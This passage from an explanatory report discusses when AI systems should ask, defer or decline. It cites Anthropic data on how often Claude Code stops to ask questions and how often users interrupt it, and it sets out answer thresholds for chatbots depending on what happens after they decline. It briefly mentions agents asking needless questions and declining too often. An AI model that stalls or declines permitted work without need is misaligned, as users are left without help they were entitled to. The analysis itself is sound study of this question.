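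When the larger model judged the smaller one's answers, the cascade gained 118% more accuracy per unit of cost on easy school science questions and 38% more on harder ones. When the small model judged its own answers, there was no clear gain. Neither arrangement clearly helped on two sets of medical exam questions. Using a strong model as the checker makes sense because checking an answer costs much less than writing one with all its working, but the medical results suggest that a checker can fail on the questions where people most want one. As in the mathematics study, these tests used the answer key in place of a human expert.

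### Software agents that stop to ask

An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as write answers. It may need help in the middle of a task, when a wrong assumption can spoil all the later steps.

The best published data on this come from a developer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code, its programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons in samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

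| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
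| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of these questions differ from a deferred photograph because the user has information that no expert could supply. Only she knows what she meant by a vague request, and she may be the only person who can grant access to a file. Deferring to her on such questions works well even if the agent is the better programmer. But if she can't program and the question is which of two technical approaches to use, she is in the same position as the nurse with the dark photograph. The agent should then either explain the choice in terms of what she wants or ask for someone more expert to make it.

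How often the agent should have asked is much harder to measure. Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. User interruptions give a rough idea of the questions it failed to ask. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, and if 32% of those interruptions supplied context or corrections, that is about 3% of turns. This figure probably includes some mistakes that the agent had no reason to ask about, and it may omit others that users never noticed. A proper test would give agents a mix of complete tasks and tasks with a necessary detail removed, then count both the missing questions and the needless ones.

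A question is more worthwhile when a wrong assumption would waste more work. Suppose a question takes the user two minutes to answer. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, so it would usually be quicker to let the agent guess and try again. The longest turns, about one in 1,000, lasted more than 45 minutes. Before a turn that long, a question saves time on average if the chance of a wrong assumption is above 2/45, or about 4%. But if the user has gone to lunch, the same question could hold up the work for an hour. An agent can reduce this delay by asking everything at the start, or by continuing with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

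This calculation assumes that somebody can undo a mistake. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For those actions, asking first is worthwhile at a much lower level of doubt.

Users can also turn off the requests for permission that Claude Code makes by default. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted more often, though, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. That makes the agent's own questions more important, because a user who no longer checks each step may miss a doubtful step.

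An agent's results can improve while people intervene less. Among Anthropic staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures cover one company and one product, and users changed along with the models, so they don't show how the results would have differed if the agent had asked more or less often.

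### Who takes the question when a chatbot declines

A programmer who gets a question from an agent is usually still at the keyboard. A person who gets "I don't know" from a chatbot may have nobody else to ask. The score of 0 for declining therefore can't be right for every chatbot. If declining is worth h to the user, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −3 as before, the model should answer when

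4p − 3 > h, or p > (3 + h) / 4

The table uses invented values of h.

| What happens after the chatbot declines | Value of declining (h) | Answer only above |
|---|---|---|
| A member of staff takes over at once | 0.6 | 90% |
| The customer waits until the office opens | 0.2 | 80% |
| The user gets no answer | 0 | 75% |
| The user turns to a worse source | −0.4 | 65% |

A bank's support chatbot could therefore reasonably decline more questions in the daytime than at night, and fewer when the staff have a long queue, as in the earlier policy for busy experts. A company could estimate h by following up a sample of customers whose questions the chatbot declined and recording how many got a right answer, how long it took and how many gave up. It could then put the matching penalty in the chatbot's instructions. In the 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues found that models declined more as the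 stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

The transfer can be automatic. Anthropic's data include agents that triage customer service requests, a use the company rates among the more autonomous. If such an agent makes a mistake, it can send a customer to someone no better placed to help than the chatbot was. A customer disputing a bill needs a person with the authority to issue a refund, and a transfer to a colleague who can only repeat the same policy mostly adds delay.

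A physician can supervise a medical chatbot in two ways. She may answer only the questions it declines. A confident error then reaches the patient unchecked, so the chatbot should use a high threshold, such as the 90% in the table. Or she may review every draft before the patient sees it. If she caught every error, the chatbot would never need to decline, ignoring the time she spends correcting drafts. If she catches half of the wrong drafts and answers those questions herself, a wrong draft is worth 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.2 on average, and the threshold falls to about 82%.

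The physician may well catch fewer errors. In the hospital experiment on withheld scores, clinicians made worse treatment decisions when they saw the AI's mostly wrong scores than when they had no AI. When the chatbot has no reliable answer, leaving a blank could therefore be safer than offering a plausible draft, provided the physician doesn't take the blank to mean that nothing is wrong.

A general chatbot has no physician or support desk to transfer the user to, so it can only escalate by telling the user whom to contact. OpenAI's HealthBench grades 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians, and emergency referrals are among its subjects. A referral is weaker than a transfer because the user may be unable to afford a doctor or may decide that the matter can wait, and the chatbot's developer will probably never find out. By contrast, people in the personal finance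 experiment who saw "No advice available" still had a list of options to choose from.

Such users often need more options than a full answer or none. A chatbot can give the part it is sure of, explain what is missing, or ask for a detail it needs to answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. A model might be only 10% sure of the day but 95% sure of the season. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, it should not give the day, but it can give the season, which may be all the user needs.
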